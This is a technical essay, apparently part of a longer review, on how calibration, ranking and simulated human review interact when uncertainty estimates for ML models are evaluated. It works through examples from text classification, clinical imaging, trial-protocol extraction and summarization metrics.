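Recalibrating a two-category model can also change which outputs rank as most uncertain, even when it keeps the order of the probabilities. Many of these models output the probability of one particular answer, such as "the patient has the condition", and the confidence is the probability of whichever answer the model chose. Suppose the probabilities for two patients are 0.45 and 0.60. The model answers no for the first, with a confidence of 0.55, and yes for the second, with a confidence of 0.60. A recalibration map that changes 0.45 to 0.30 and 0.60 to 0.52 keeps both answers and the order of the probabilities, but the confidences become 0.70 and 0.52, so the answer for the second patient is now the more uncertain one. The invariance argument covers strictly increasing changes to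 the uncertainty score itself, but not every such change to the probabilities used to compute it.

*An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) examined a model that predicts 25 clinical conditions. Discarding low-confidence predictions improved the results less, or even made them worse, for conditions with a higher calibration error among the patients who had them. The paper concludes that calibration drives performance under selective prediction, which seems to contradict the argument that calibration and ranking are separate properties. If a model systematically understates the probability of a rare condition, it predicts a confident "no" for the patients it misses, and those errors rank among its most certain predictions. Correcting the probabilities could then improve the ranking too. A shortage of examples may also have harmed both. Either explanation is compatible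 with calibration and ranking being separate properties that went together across the conditions of one clinical dataset.

### A comparison across seven languages

Real uncertainty scores also separate the two properties. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* trained multilingual BERT, a fairly small language model, to classify sentences as simple or complex. The training data covered Arabic, English, French, Hindi and Russian. Further tests added Catalan and Spanish, using news articles and pairs of entries from Wikipedia and Vikidia, an encyclopedia for children.

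The paper compares nine uncertainty methods, by its own count, using nine metrics. Two metrics measure ranking, three measure calibration, and four measure what happens when the model withholds its least certain answers. The researchers calculated Kendall's correlation between the metrics for the five training languages. This correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two metrics agree on which results are better.

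| AUROC compared with | Arabic | English | French | Hindi | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | −0.15 | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.17 | −0.08 |
| Calibration slope | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Normalized area under the removal curve | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.57 |

The first row is close to zero in every language. It would be strongly negative if the methods that ranked well were also well calibrated, because a lower calibration error is better. The third row is high because that metric, like the PRR, places the removal curve on a scale between random order and perfect order.

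The calibration slope appears to be an exception. It is the slope of a straight line fitted to correctness against confidence, and its ideal value is 1. The line slopes upwards only if right outputs have a higher average confidence than wrong ones, so the metric partly measures separation and should correlate somewhat with AUROC.

The data also provide a natural test of the invariance argument. The task has only two categories, so top probability and entropy rank the outputs identically. The researchers converted each score to a confidence by rescaling it and subtracting it from 1, which gave the two methods different confidence values for the same ranking.

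| | AUROC, both scores | Calibration error, top probability | Calibration error, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| English | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| French | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Russian | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

Withholding the most uncertain 5% of the Arabic sentences raised macro-F1 by 1.51 percentage points with either score.

Other methods came close to the two counterexamples. On the Arabic sentences, a score based on how isolated a sentence was from nearby training examples had the lowest calibration error, 0.11, but also the lowest AUROC, 0.58, so choosing a method by calibration error would have meant choosing the worst ranking. A hybrid of top probability and distance from the training data had one of the better AUROCs, 0.67, and by far the highest calibration error, 0.34.

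The paper's main result is that withholding the most uncertain 10% of answers raised macro-F1 from 0.81 to 0.85. Its baseline table gives an average of 0.83, and its appendix puts the overall gain at 3.4 percentage points, so the improvement is probably between 0.03 and 0.04. The 0.85 is a removal score, calculated on the remaining 90% of answers. The researchers obtained it by ranking answers by top probability. Ranking them by entropy would have produced the same gain with a higher calibration error, so the gain is not evidence that the model's confidences are accurate.

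### Rank-calibration

Rank-calibration lies between calibration and mere ordering. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *Uncertainty in Language Models* because many uncertainty scores for text have no fixed scale, so nobody can calculate their expected calibration error. A score is rank-calibrated if lower uncertainty always means higher quality on average. For example, if an output is among the least uncertain 10%, the average quality of outputs at that level of uncertainty should also be in the top 10%.

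The rank-calibration error measures departures from this rule. The evaluator sorts the outputs by uncertainty, divides them into equal groups and finds the average quality of each. For each group, the evaluator then calculates the share of other groups with lower uncertainty and the share with equal or higher quality. The error is the average difference between the two shares.

For example, suppose five groups, from least to most uncertain, have accuracies of 0.95, 0.80, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.30. The second and third are in the wrong order. Of the other four groups, one quarter are less uncertain than the second and one half are more accurate, a difference of 0.25. The third group also has a difference of 0.25, and the rest have a difference of 0. The error is the average difference, 0.5/5, or 0.10.

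On trivia questions answered by GPT-3.5, Huang and colleagues found an error of 0.038 for a score based on the answer's probability, and 0.151 for one based on how much repeated answers to the same question differed. The second score gave high uncertainty to many good answers.

When outputs are simply right or wrong, there is provably exactly one strictly decreasing map that turns a given rank-calibrated score into a calibrated confidence. Every calibrated confidence is also rank-calibrated. But the sizes of the two kinds of calibration error are unrelated, since for any two values above 0 and up to 0.5, some confidence measure has the first as its rank-calibration error and the second as its expected calibration error.

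The slope of the replacement curve is the error rate among the outputs being replaced, so a score is rank-calibrated if the curve never becomes steeper as the ratio rises, apart from random variation. The 20 Newsgroups bands pass this test at the ratios Zhang and colleagues reported, because accuracy rises from each band to the next.

An elimination-ratio result can therefore count against calibration, though it cannot establish it. If a model's confidences are calibrated, outputs with higher confidence are right more often. So a curve that clearly steepens, or that runs below the random line on a large test set, shows that the confidences are not calibrated.

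Rank-calibration does not guarantee a useful ranking, however. Suppose another score's five groups have accuracies of 0.74, 0.72, 0.70, 0.68 and 0.66, from least to most uncertain. Accuracy falls as uncertainty rises, so the rank-calibration error is 0. The overall accuracy is 0.70, as in the earlier example of five groups. Replacing the most uncertain fifth of the outputs gives a gain of 0.068, compared with 0.06 for random order and 0.14 for the score with a rank-calibration error of 0.10. The constant confidence of 0.6 is an extreme case. It is calibrated, and therefore rank-calibrated, but it gives every output the same rank.

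Applying a strictly increasing or decreasing function to the scores cannot lower a high rank-calibration error. Huang and colleagues instead used histogram binning, which replaces each score with the average quality observed in its band and can therefore reverse the order of bands. On one set of reading-comprehension questions, this lowered the rank-calibration error of an entropy score from 0.100 to 0.037. This kind of recalibration would also change an elimination-ratio result.

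### How recent papers use "well-calibrated"

Some recent papers call confidence scores well calibrated when their evidence is about ranking. *Sem-Detect* (Duarte, Tufts and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that sorts peer reviews of scientific papers into human-written, AI-polished and fully AI-generated. The paper calls the program's confidence scores "well-calibrated" because right predictions have an average confidence of 0.91 and wrong ones 0.72. These averages show that the scores are higher, on average, for right predictions than for wrong ones. A model that was right only half the time could have the same two averages, and its average confidence would then be 0.815, more than 0.3 above its accuracy.

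Other figures in the paper are more relevant to calibration and suggest that the detector may be close to calibrated on average. Weighting its accuracy on each type of review by the number of reviews of that type gives an overall accuracy of about 0.88, assuming the test set has the same mix as the full dataset. The two confidence averages then imply an average confidence of about 0.89. However, overconfidence at some confidence levels and underconfidence at others could cancel out in these averages.

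In *Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation*, Zhou, Toussaint and colleagues (2026) work on a model that outlines objects in images and assigns an uncertainty to each pixel. They report improvements in three "calibration metrics", averaged over 23 datasets that differ from the training data.

| Metric | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patch accuracy against patch uncertainty (higher is better) | 55.40 | 63.72 |
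| Area under the risk-coverage curve (lower is better) | 0.102 | 0.092 |
| Expected calibration error (lower is better) | 0.123 | 0.117 |

The area under the risk-coverage curve averages the error rate among the remaining outputs as the evaluator removes the uncertain ones, so it depends on how the outputs are ranked and on overall accuracy. The patch metric uses fixed uncertainty cut-offs to count regions that are accurate and certain or inaccurate and uncertain. It therefore depends on the scale of the scores, but it treats all values on the same side of a cut-off alike. Only the third metric compares stated confidence with observed accuracy, and it improved by 0.006. Zhou and colleagues found this improvement on 17 of the 23 datasets, so it is probably real, but most of the evidence for better "calibration" concerns ranking.

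Confusing calibration with ranking also affects the remedies that papers propose. *MADE* found that reasoning models ranked their errors poorly when labelling reports of medical device problems, with a median PRR of 0.21, and judged them unsuitable for deciding which cases to send to an expert "without further calibration". But most calibration methods barely change the order of a model's uncertainty scores, so they would do little to improve its ranking. One of these reasoning models, a version of Qwen3, had the lowest calibration error in the benchmark, 0.45 on the labels that belonged to each report, but a PRR of only 0.34. A fine-tuned Llama model had a higher calibration error, 0.52, and the best PRR, 0.63.

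Other authors distinguish calibration from ranking. Del and colleagues chose AUROC for their reasoning models because stated confidences are often on the wrong scale and agreement between a few samples can take only a few values. Either signal might rank answers well without being calibrated. *Knowing What You Know* (2026) trained a separate model to estimate the probability that a person would confirm a prediction about a business transaction. It reports an expected calibration error of 0.037 as evidence that this estimate is calibrated, and an AUROC of 0.845 as evidence that it anticipates corrections.

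### Which decisions need calibration

When people review a fixed share of a model's outputs, the confidence estimates only have to rank the outputs well. *Knowing What You Know* sent the 20% of transactions with the lowest confidence estimates to human reviewers, and 92.5% of those predictions needed correction. Any strictly increasing change to the estimates would have selected the same transactions, because it would have kept their order.

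The scale of the scores doesn't matter as long as they all come from one source. It does matter if a company merges the outputs of two models into a single queue. If an overconfident model assigns its errors confidences of 0.90 to 0.93 and a second model assigns its right answers 0.6, the queue will place all of the first model's errors behind those right answers, even if each model ranks its own outputs perfectly.

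A cost-based threshold needs calibrated confidences. Chow's rule, which Brom applies, uses the costs of errors and reviews to set the confidence above which a system accepts an output without review. If an error costs nine times as much as a review, the threshold is about 0.89. In the second counterexample, every confidence is at least 0.90, so the system accepts all ten outputs, and the four errors cost as much as 36 reviews. A quota of four reviews would have caught them all at a ninth of the cost. In the first counterexample, every confidence is 0.6, so the system sends all ten outputs for review at a cost of ten reviews, which is the best anyone can do without knowing which outputs are more doubtful. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) assumes calibrated probabilities for this kind of planning and advises users to check calibration before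 choosing a threshold.

Forecasts of the remaining error also need calibration. If confidences are calibrated, summing 1 − confidence over the outputs in a batch gives the expected number of errors without labeling the batch. The constant confidence of 0.6 gives a forecast of four errors in ten outputs, which is correct. The confidences from 0.99 to 0.90 give a forecast of 0.55 errors, when there are four.

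An evaluator can use labelled examples to set a threshold even when the scores are not calibrated. *SafeGround* (2026) does this for models that find the right place to click on a screen. On the labelled examples, it picks the cut-off on the raw uncertainty score that accepts the most predictions while keeping the share of wrong ones among them below a chosen level. The paper calls this calibrating the threshold, but the scores keep their original values and need not be probabilities. The method does require new inputs to resemble the labelled ones. If they are harder, the same cut-off can let through a larger share of errors than the user allowed.

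## How well the test stands in for human review

Whether an organization sends outputs to people by quota or by threshold, somebody then has to review them. Elimination-ratio evaluation simulates that person by copying correct answers from the labelled test set. The simulation makes four assumptions:

- The reviewer is always right.
- Every output takes the same effort to review.
- The whole batch is available for sorting before review begins.
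- The labels in the test set are correct.

### Reviewers who make mistakes

Suppose the reviewer gives the right answer on a share h of the flagged outputs (the ones sent for review). The model's own answers stand for the remaining share, 1 − r, and their average is the removal score. The result is:

total score = (1 − r) × removal score + r × h

On 20 Newsgroups, Zhang and colleagues' best method had a removal score of 0.918 at an elimination ratio of 30%. A perfect reviewer of the removed 30% would bring the overall score to 0.943. A reviewer who is right 80% of the time would bring it to 0.7 × 0.918 + 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.883.

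Review helps only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on the flagged outputs. At an elimination ratio of 30%, the model was right on about 46% of the flagged documents. A reviewer less accurate than that on these documents would lower overall accuracy.

The gain can also be written in terms of errors:

gain = r × (model's error rate on flagged outputs − reviewer's error rate on them)

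Here that is 0.3 × (0.54 − 0.20), or about 0.10. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, derive the version for a reviewer who makes no errors. They study software that helps people moderate online comments. They call the error-free moderator a simplifying assumption and leave tests with real moderators to future work.

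The break-even point rises with the ratio because the model is more often right further down the list. In the first four tenths of the 20 Newsgroups list, starting with the most uncertain, its accuracy was about 30%, 49%, 60% and 76%. For every 100 documents checked, a perfect reviewer would therefore correct about 70 in the first tenth, 51 in the second, 40 in the third, 24 in the fourth, and 6 in the remaining 60% of the list.

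For a reviewer with an accuracy of 0.8, the net improvement per 100 documents is about 50, 31, 20 and 4 in the four most uncertain groups, from most to least uncertain. In the least uncertain 60% of documents, review causes a net loss of 14 per 100. The table gives the total score for four reviewers, calculated from the same figures.

| Elimination ratio | h = 1 | h = 0.9 | h = 0.8 | h = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
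| 0% | 0.781 | 0.781 | 0.781 | 0.781 |
| 10% | 0.852 | 0.842 | 0.832 | 0.822 |
| 20% | 0.902 | 0.882 | 0.862 | 0.842 |
| 30% | 0.943 | 0.913 | 0.883 | 0.853 |
| 40% | 0.966 | 0.926 | 0.886 | 0.846 |
| 100% | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.800 | 0.700 |

With h = 0.7, the score is already falling at 40%. The standard test cannot show such a turning point because it assumes a perfect reviewer, who never lowers accuracy. Even this table may overstate the scores, since it assumes that the reviewer is equally accurate on every document, and documents that confuse the model may confuse people too.

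### Errors that review misses

Even a perfect reviewer corrects only the errors in the documents flagged for review. At an elimination ratio of 30% on 20 Newsgroups, 8.2% of the unflagged documents have the wrong label, which is 5.7% of all documents. The model's original error rate was 21.9%, so about a quarter of its errors remain, all in documents with lower uncertainty scores than those the reviewer saw. Raising the ratio to 40% still leaves about 15% of the original errors.

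Farr, Cruickshank and colleagues (2024) found something similar when language models labelled texts for social science research, in *LLM Confidence Evaluation Measures in Zero-Shot CSS Classification*. They assume that people correctly relabel whatever the model got wrong. In one task, judging a writer's stance on an issue, the least confident 20% of one model's labels contained about half of its errors. That model was right 75.6% of the time, so about 61% of those labels were wrong, compared with about 15% of the rest.

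The confidence score in that result combined three models, and it performed much worse elsewhere. Farr and colleagues plot the share of errors found against the share of labels checked and report the area under the curve. Checking labels in random order would give an area of 50 out of 100. The area was 73.2 for stance but only 54.3 when the same model labelled political ideology.

Confident errors may also have a common cause. Kivlichan and colleagues warn that models trained to detect abusive comments can rely too much on particular words or dialects. Such a model may be confidently wrong about a group's reclaimed slurs or a comment that quotes abuse to oppose it. Sorting by uncertainty puts these comments near the bottom of the list, so no moderator will review them.

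The usual safeguard is to spend part of the reviewing time on a random sample of unflagged outputs. In the 20 Newsgroups case, a sample of 50 unflagged documents would contain about four errors. Reviewing this sample would correct few errors, but it would give an estimate of the remaining error rate, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

### Doctors and models reading ultrasound scans

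Konuk, Welch and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, replaced the perfect reviewer with decisions that real doctors had made about whether ovarian tumours in ultrasound images were benign or malignant. The data covered 3,652 patients at 20 centres in eight countries, and laboratory examination of the tissue supplied the correct diagnoses. Sixty-six doctors, half of them experts, took part, and about 14 assessed each scan.

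In the simulation, the model diagnosed the patients it was surest about and a doctor diagnosed the rest. Konuk and colleagues picked one doctor at random for each patient, so the simulated reviewer made real doctors' mistakes. They tested seven kinds of model, and every combination of model and doctors did better than either alone when the right share of patients was referred. On scans from machines missing from the training data, the combination improved F1 by about 4% over both the model and the doctors, while doctors read only about a quarter of the cases.

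The curves peaked, as the formula predicts for an imperfect reviewer. When the test patients came from the same centres as the training data, one model did best with 40% of patients referred to doctors, and another with 5%. Referring more made the results worse.

Finding the peak requires labelled data from the place where the system will be used. A cut-off chosen on validation data came close to the best result for new patients at the same centres. At unfamiliar hospitals it sent too few patients to doctors, although the model and doctors together still did better than either alone.

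Christiansen, Konuk and colleagues used the same data with stronger models in *International multicenter validation of AI-driven ultrasound detection of ovarian cancer* (2025). On 2,660 patients from centres that each model had not seen in training, the models were 86.3% accurate, the experts 82.6% and the other doctors 77.7%. Sending a random 30% of these patients to experts would lower the models' accuracy to about 85.2%. In a simulation with a perfect reviewer, it would instead rise to 90.4%.

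Referring the least certain patients could still help if experts do better than the model on those patients. The study gives little reason to expect this, because doctors' performance dropped sharply when they rated their own diagnosis as uncertain, while the models' performance on the same patients dropped only modestly. However, the patients doctors find hard may not be the ones the model is unsure about.

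Christiansen and colleagues also simulated another workflow, in which a model and a non-expert each made a diagnosis and an expert decided when they disagreed. This raised F1 from 77.2% under current practice to 82.7%, with 63% fewer referrals to experts, but the models alone scored higher, at 83.5%. As models improve, reviewers must be more accurate to break even, and the gain simulated with perfect review becomes a poorer guide to the real gain.

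The doctors in both studies saw only images, without the patient's history, so they may do better in a clinic. The method is also expensive, because it needs a doctor's assessment of every test patient. For that reason, one of the paper's peer reviewers doubted that many other researchers could use it.

### Reviewers who see the model's answer

The doctors diagnosed patients without knowing what the model had concluded. Many reviewers start from the model's answer instead, and they can go wrong in two ways, by approving a wrong answer or by spoiling a right one. If a is the model's accuracy on the flagged outputs, c the share of wrong ones that the reviewer corrects, and s the share of right ones that the reviewer spoils, then:

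h = a × (1 − s) + (1 − a) × c

With the 20 Newsgroups value of a = 0.46, h is about 0.82 if a reviewer corrects 70% of the errors and changes 5% of the right answers to wrong ones. If the reviewer approves everything, h equals a, so the gain is zero however good the uncertainty scores are.

*AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (Babaeipour, Charest and Wright, 2026) describes software that extracts details such as eligibility criteria and visit schedules from clinical trial plans. GPT-5 built an answer key by comparing three candidate answers for each item and giving a final answer with a confidence level. Two experts then divided the 40 items with the lowest confidence between them and confirmed 35 of the answers. Both experts also checked 24 items chosen at random from the rest and confirmed all 24.

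Even among the 40 most uncertain items, the experts found only one error per eight checks. If their verdicts are right, the model was 87.5% accurate on those items, so a reviewer working independently would have to be more accurate than that to improve the answer key.

The sample is too small to establish that the confidence scores ranked the items well. If the five rejected answers had fallen at random among the 64 items, all five would have landed in the low-confidence group about 9% of the time. Finding no errors in the 24 high-confidence answers is also compatible with an error rate of up to about 12%. And because the experts were shown the model's answers, they may have confirmed some out of deference to the model.

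In a separate experiment, Babaeipour and colleagues had 13 trial coordinators extract the same kinds of information. Each coordinator did one task from scratch and one by checking and correcting the software's draft. Weighted by the number of tasks, the reported scores average 62.6 out of 100 for work from scratch and 72.7 for corrected drafts. With the same weights, the software's unreviewed output on the full set of trial plans averages 70.2.

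Human review seems to have added two or three points, while a perfect reviewer would have added about 30. The coordinators raised the score for eligibility criteria from 77.6 to 94.3, but their corrected drafts scored slightly lower than the software's average for adverse events, treatments and visit schedules.

The comparison is rough. Each coordinator worked on only two of the 23 trial plans, and the answer key was more detailed than what people usually record, which lowers everyone's score. The coordinators also had no uncertainty scores to direct their attention. Still, correcting a draft took them a median of 90 minutes, compared with 150 minutes for working from scratch.

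### Unequal reviewing time

The elimination ratio counts outputs, but reviewers are usually limited by time. In the example of 1,000 documents, the 100 most uncertain contain 60 errors and a random 100 contain 20. If the uncertain documents take three times as long to read, the reviewer could check 300 random documents in the same time and find about 60 errors, so the ranking would save no time.

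Uncertain items can easily be longer than average. In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5-mini to read cancer patients' treatment histories and decide, at each change of treatment, whether a new stage, called a line of therapy, had begun. The confidence for a patient was the product of the confidences for the separate decisions. If each decision has a confidence of 0.95, the product is 0.90 for a patient with two decisions and 0.60 for a patient with ten.

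The model gave 96% of its decisions a stated confidence of at least 8 out of 10, so its ranking of patients depended largely on the length of their histories. Oni and colleagues measure review effort by the share of patients reviewed, which probably understates the work when the longest histories come first. An evaluator can correct for this by recording review times, or at least the number of decisions per patient, and plotting the score against hours instead of the share of outputs.

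### Reviewing in rounds

The standard test sorts the outputs once, as if all of them were ready for review at the same time. Review often happens in rounds, and the correct answers from each round can improve the ranking for the next. Oni and colleagues simulated this with 136 patients whom clinicians had already classified for an earlier study. They drew 100 samples of 100 patients and simulated reviewing seven patients per round. After each round, they gave the model the clinicians' decisions as examples.

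They compared four ways of choosing which patient to review next. Their method estimates confidence from how often clinicians have overturned the model on similar changes of treatment. Perfect selection always picks a patient whose current classification contains an error. The table gives the share of patients clinicians had to review before at most 5% of all patients still had an error.

| Selection | Share of patients reviewed |
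|---|---|
| Random | 81.9% |
| Model's stated confidence | 62.2% |
| Confidence from clinicians' past decisions | 44.6% |
| Perfect | 29.8% |

Selecting by stated confidence achieved 38% of the saving that perfect selection would bring, and the new method achieved 72%. The new method's lead shrank when it was updated less often. It needed 27% to 28% fewer rounds than stated confidence with up to seven patients per round, but only 19% fewer with 20 per round. A test that sorts everything once may therefore underestimate a system that learns from its reviewers.

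The simulation also uses the labels to stop as soon as the error has fallen to 5%. A team using the model in practice has no such labels and needs calibrated confidences to estimate the remaining error. With the new method, the estimate fell to 5% when clinicians had reviewed a median of 56% of patients, although the true error had already fallen to 5% at 42%. With the model's stated confidence, the estimate did not fall to 5% until clinicians had reviewed 84%.

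These results come from one database and one disease. Two samples of 100 from the same 136 patients share about 74 on average, so the narrow interval around the 44.6% (43.5% to 45.7%) gives little idea of how well the method would work on other patients. The simulated clinician was also right by definition, because the recorded classification served as both the clinician's review and the correct answer.

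### Disputed labels

A recorded classification is a doubtful standard for judging a model's output in cases where experts tend to disagree. In the cancer study, some patients stopped a pair of drugs and later resumed the same pair. Clinicians counted this as a new line of therapy 47% of the time. Such cases made up 2% of the treatment changes but 14% of the model's errors.

In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) directly measured disagreement among radiologists on 500 chest X-rays. Five radiologists voted on each finding, and the majority vote served as the correct answer. Three other radiologists matched that answer about 95% of the time when the five were unanimous, but 63% of the time when they split 3 to 2. These rates are roughly what one would expect if a new radiologist sided with the majority as often as a panel member did.

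The models also did worse on the disputed X-rays. The table gives the accuracy of two older models and the average accuracy of the three radiologists on lung opacity (a cloudy area on the image).

| Panel's vote | X-rays | Gemini 3 | GPT-5.1 | Other radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 106 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| 4 to 1 | 125 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| 5 to 0 | 269 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

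On the 3-to-2 X-rays, a perfect reviewer would raise accuracy by 0.41 or 0.42, but one of the actual radiologists would raise it by only 0.03 or 0.04. On the unanimous X-rays, the figures are 0.11 and 0.07. The simulation would therefore show a much larger benefit per check on the 3-to-2 X-rays, even though real review helped less on those than on the unanimous ones. Real review also helped less on the 3-to-2 X-rays in five of the six combinations of these two models with three findings. The exception was GPT-5.1 on enlarged hearts.

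Elangovan and colleagues grouped the X-rays by the panel's votes rather than by the models' uncertainty, so their results do not show which X-rays an uncertainty score would flag. Models also do not always do worse on cases that experts disagree about. When the task was to spot medical devices, both models did slightly better on X-rays with a 4-to-1 vote than on unanimous ones.

A majority label records what most of a panel thought. If the vote was 3 to 2, one person changing their mind would reverse the label and change whether the model was counted as wrong. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement, and an evaluator can do the same with elimination curves if several people have labelled each item. The ultrasound studies avoid this problem because a tissue examination determines the diagnosis independently of the doctors.

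Plain labelling mistakes also distort the test. If the model is right and the label is wrong, the evaluator counts an error, often a confident one. Replacing the output with the label then raises the measured score but makes the answer worse.

### The case for a perfect reviewer

Evaluators still have a good reason to assume a perfect reviewer, because it isolates the quality of the uncertainty scores from the quality of the people reviewing. Suppose two scores rank the outputs of one model, and the reviewer has the same accuracy h on the outputs that either score flags. At a given ratio r, the reviewer adds r × h to both totals, so h cancels out of the difference between them. On 20 Newsgroups, two of the scores that Zhang and colleagues tested start from the same accuracy of 0.781 and have removal scores of 0.918 and 0.892 at 30%. The better score leads by 0.7 × 0.026, or 0.018, whether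 the reviewer is perfect or right 70% of the time.

Assuming perfect reviewers also makes results comparable between research groups. In the ultrasound data, experts scored about five F1 points higher than the other doctors, so two groups testing the same uncertainty score with different doctors would report different results. Kivlichan and colleagues separately report the share of reviewed outputs that the model had wrong and the accuracy of the whole system. In their tests, a dropout method was sometimes best at identifying errors but never gave the best overall system, because its predictions were weaker.

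This defence depends on h being the same for both scores. Suppose each score flags 100 of the 1,000 documents. The first score's 100 include 60 errors, but many of the documents are ambiguous, and the reviewer gets only 70 right. The second score's 100 include 50 errors, and the reviewer gets 90 right. A perfect reviewer would correct 60 errors with the first score and 50 with the second, so the first would rank higher. The real reviewer raises the number of right answers from 40 to 70 with the first score, a gain of 30, and from 50 to 90 with the second, a gain of 40, so the second is more useful in practice.

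An evaluator can check for this by having reviewers label only a sample of the documents that each score flags, without seeing the model's answers. The evaluator then replaces h in the formula with the measured accuracies.

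## Free-text outputs and the choice of score

The quality of translations, summaries and long answers is usually a matter of degree, and the "truth" in the test set is usually just one of many equally good texts. The elimination-ratio procedure can handle graded quality, but which uncertainty score performs best can depend on the choice of quality score.

### One reference among many acceptable texts

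Traditional quality scores for free text, such as the ROUGE family, count the words an output shares with a reference text. One ROUGE score, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. It then divides twice the length of that series by the total number of words in the two texts.

*Can We Trust the Performance Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with an example. If the reference is "The cat chased the mouse", the paraphrase "The mouse was pursued by the kitty" has only two words in the same order as the reference and scores 4/12, or 0.33. "The dog chased the mouse" names the wrong animal but scores 8/10, or 0.80. Replacing the correct paraphrase with the reference therefore adds 0.67 to the total score, while replacing the false sentence adds only 0.20.

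Suppose a model writes ten summaries, each scored by word overlap with its reference. Two are correct paraphrases that score 0.4, two contain a one-word factual error and score 0.9, and the other six match their references and score 1. The table shows the gains at an elimination ratio of 20%, measured first by word overlap and then by the share of summaries that are true.

| Summaries replaced | Gain in word overlap | Gain in share of true summaries |
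|---|---|---|
| The two false ones | 0.020 | 0.20 |
| The two paraphrases | 0.120 | 0.00 |
| A random two (average) | 0.028 | 0.04 |

An uncertainty score that ranks both factual errors as most uncertain does worse than chance when outputs are graded by word overlap, while one that ranks the two paraphrases as most uncertain does as well as a perfect ranking. The test therefore rewards flagging unusual wording over flagging mistakes. A real reviewer would not change the paraphrases, so the gain of 0.12 would not occur in practice.

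The simulated reviewer also has an unfair advantage, because the evaluator inserts the reference itself, which scores 1 by construction. A person who rewrote a false summary in their own words might produce a true one that scores 0.4, and the measured score would fall by 0.5. If the inserted texts all have the same score, its value affects the gain but not PRRs calculated by replacement. Changing it shifts the uncertainty, random and perfect curves equally at each ratio, so the differences between them stay the same.

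### Averages and pooled scores

Some text scores are computed over a whole test set rather than averaged over its items. BLEU, the traditional score for translation, pools the counts of matching words and phrases across all sentences before dividing. Word error rate often works the same way, with simpler arithmetic.

Suppose a speech recognizer produces a two-word transcript with one wrong word and a 20-word transcript with two wrong words.

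| | Average of the two error rates | Pooled error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before replacement | 30% | 3/22, or 13.6% |
| After replacing the short transcript | 5% | 2/22, or 9.1% |
| After replacing the long transcript | 25% | 1/22, or 4.5% |

Perfect order starts with the short transcript if the evaluator averages the two rates, and with the long one if they pool the words. The formula for converting removal scores also fails for the pooled rate. Removing the short transcript leaves an error rate of 2/20, or 10%. For an error measure, the formula multiplies this by 1 − r to give 5%, but the true pooled rate after replacement is 9.1%. With pooled scores, as with F1, the evaluator has to recalculate the score from the full set at every ratio.

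### Translation and speech recognition

Malinin and Gales avoided the problem by scoring each sentence separately and averaging the results. This was an early use of replacement on generated text, with the references as the correct answers. They tested groups of ten translation models or six speech models. The models in each group differed only in the random choices at the start of training and the order of the training data.

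| Test set | PRR, probability of the output | PRR, entropy at each step |
|---|---|---|
| English to German | 0.458 | 0.281 |
| English to French | 0.390 | 0.259 |
| Audiobooks, clear speech | 0.659 | 0.612 |
| Audiobooks, harder speech | 0.717 | 0.688 |
| Meetings | 0.668 | 0.572 |

The first uncertainty score uses only the average log-probability of the tokens that the system chose. The second also uses the probabilities of the tokens it did not choose. Malinin and Gales explain that these other tokens add irrelevant information, especially in translation. For example, a translation system may split probability between two good synonyms, which raises the entropy even though either would be correct.

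The authors attribute the lower PRRs for translation to BLEU. A high BLEU score indicates a good translation, but a low one may only mean that the translation and the reference use different words. A confident, accurate translation can therefore count against the uncertainty score. The results for meetings support this explanation. Errors were spread fairly evenly over the outputs, as in translation, yet the PRR was as high as for audiobooks, so the even spread alone cannot explain the low PRRs for translation. However, speech and translation also differ in other ways, and the authors say that human ratings would be a better test, though more expensive.

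### Thirty-one ways to score a summary

He et al. tested how much the choice of quality score matters for summaries. They combined 31 quality scores with 14 uncertainty methods, three models (BART, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5) and three datasets. The scores cover relevance, consistency with the facts, coherence and fluency, and many of them are ratings from GPT-3.5. An earlier version, in He's dissertation, used 26 quality scores and two datasets.

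The table shows some of the PRRs for Llama 2 on 1,906 emails. "Distance" is how far an email lies from the training data. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "yes" when asked whether its own summary is true.

| Quality score | Sequence probability | Distance | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.21 | 0.27 | −0.02 |
| SummaC, consistency with the email | −0.13 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| UniEval, coherence | 0.18 | 0.22 | −0.76 |
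| GPT-3.5, consistency, judged against the reference | −0.25 | −0.01 | −0.08 |
| GPT-3.5, consistency, judged against the email | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.19 |

Among the six methods the paper reports for this model and dataset, P(True) ranks last under ROUGE-L and first under SummaC, while sequence probability falls from second to last. Chance is unlikely to explain these changes, because useless uncertainty scores on 1,906 emails would usually give PRRs within a few hundredths of zero. The last two rows differ only in the text that GPT-3.5 compared with the summary, yet the PRR for sequence probability changes sign.

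It is unclear whether these PRRs come from replacement or removal. The paper's formula sums the losses of the remaining outputs without dividing by their number, which is equivalent to replacement. Under that formula, the PRR cannot go below −1, because reversing an order only reverses the sign of its PRR. But the paper's results for news articles include a PRR of −1.10, for P(True) with UniEval coherence. Removal can produce such values, so the software probably divided by the number of remaining outputs.

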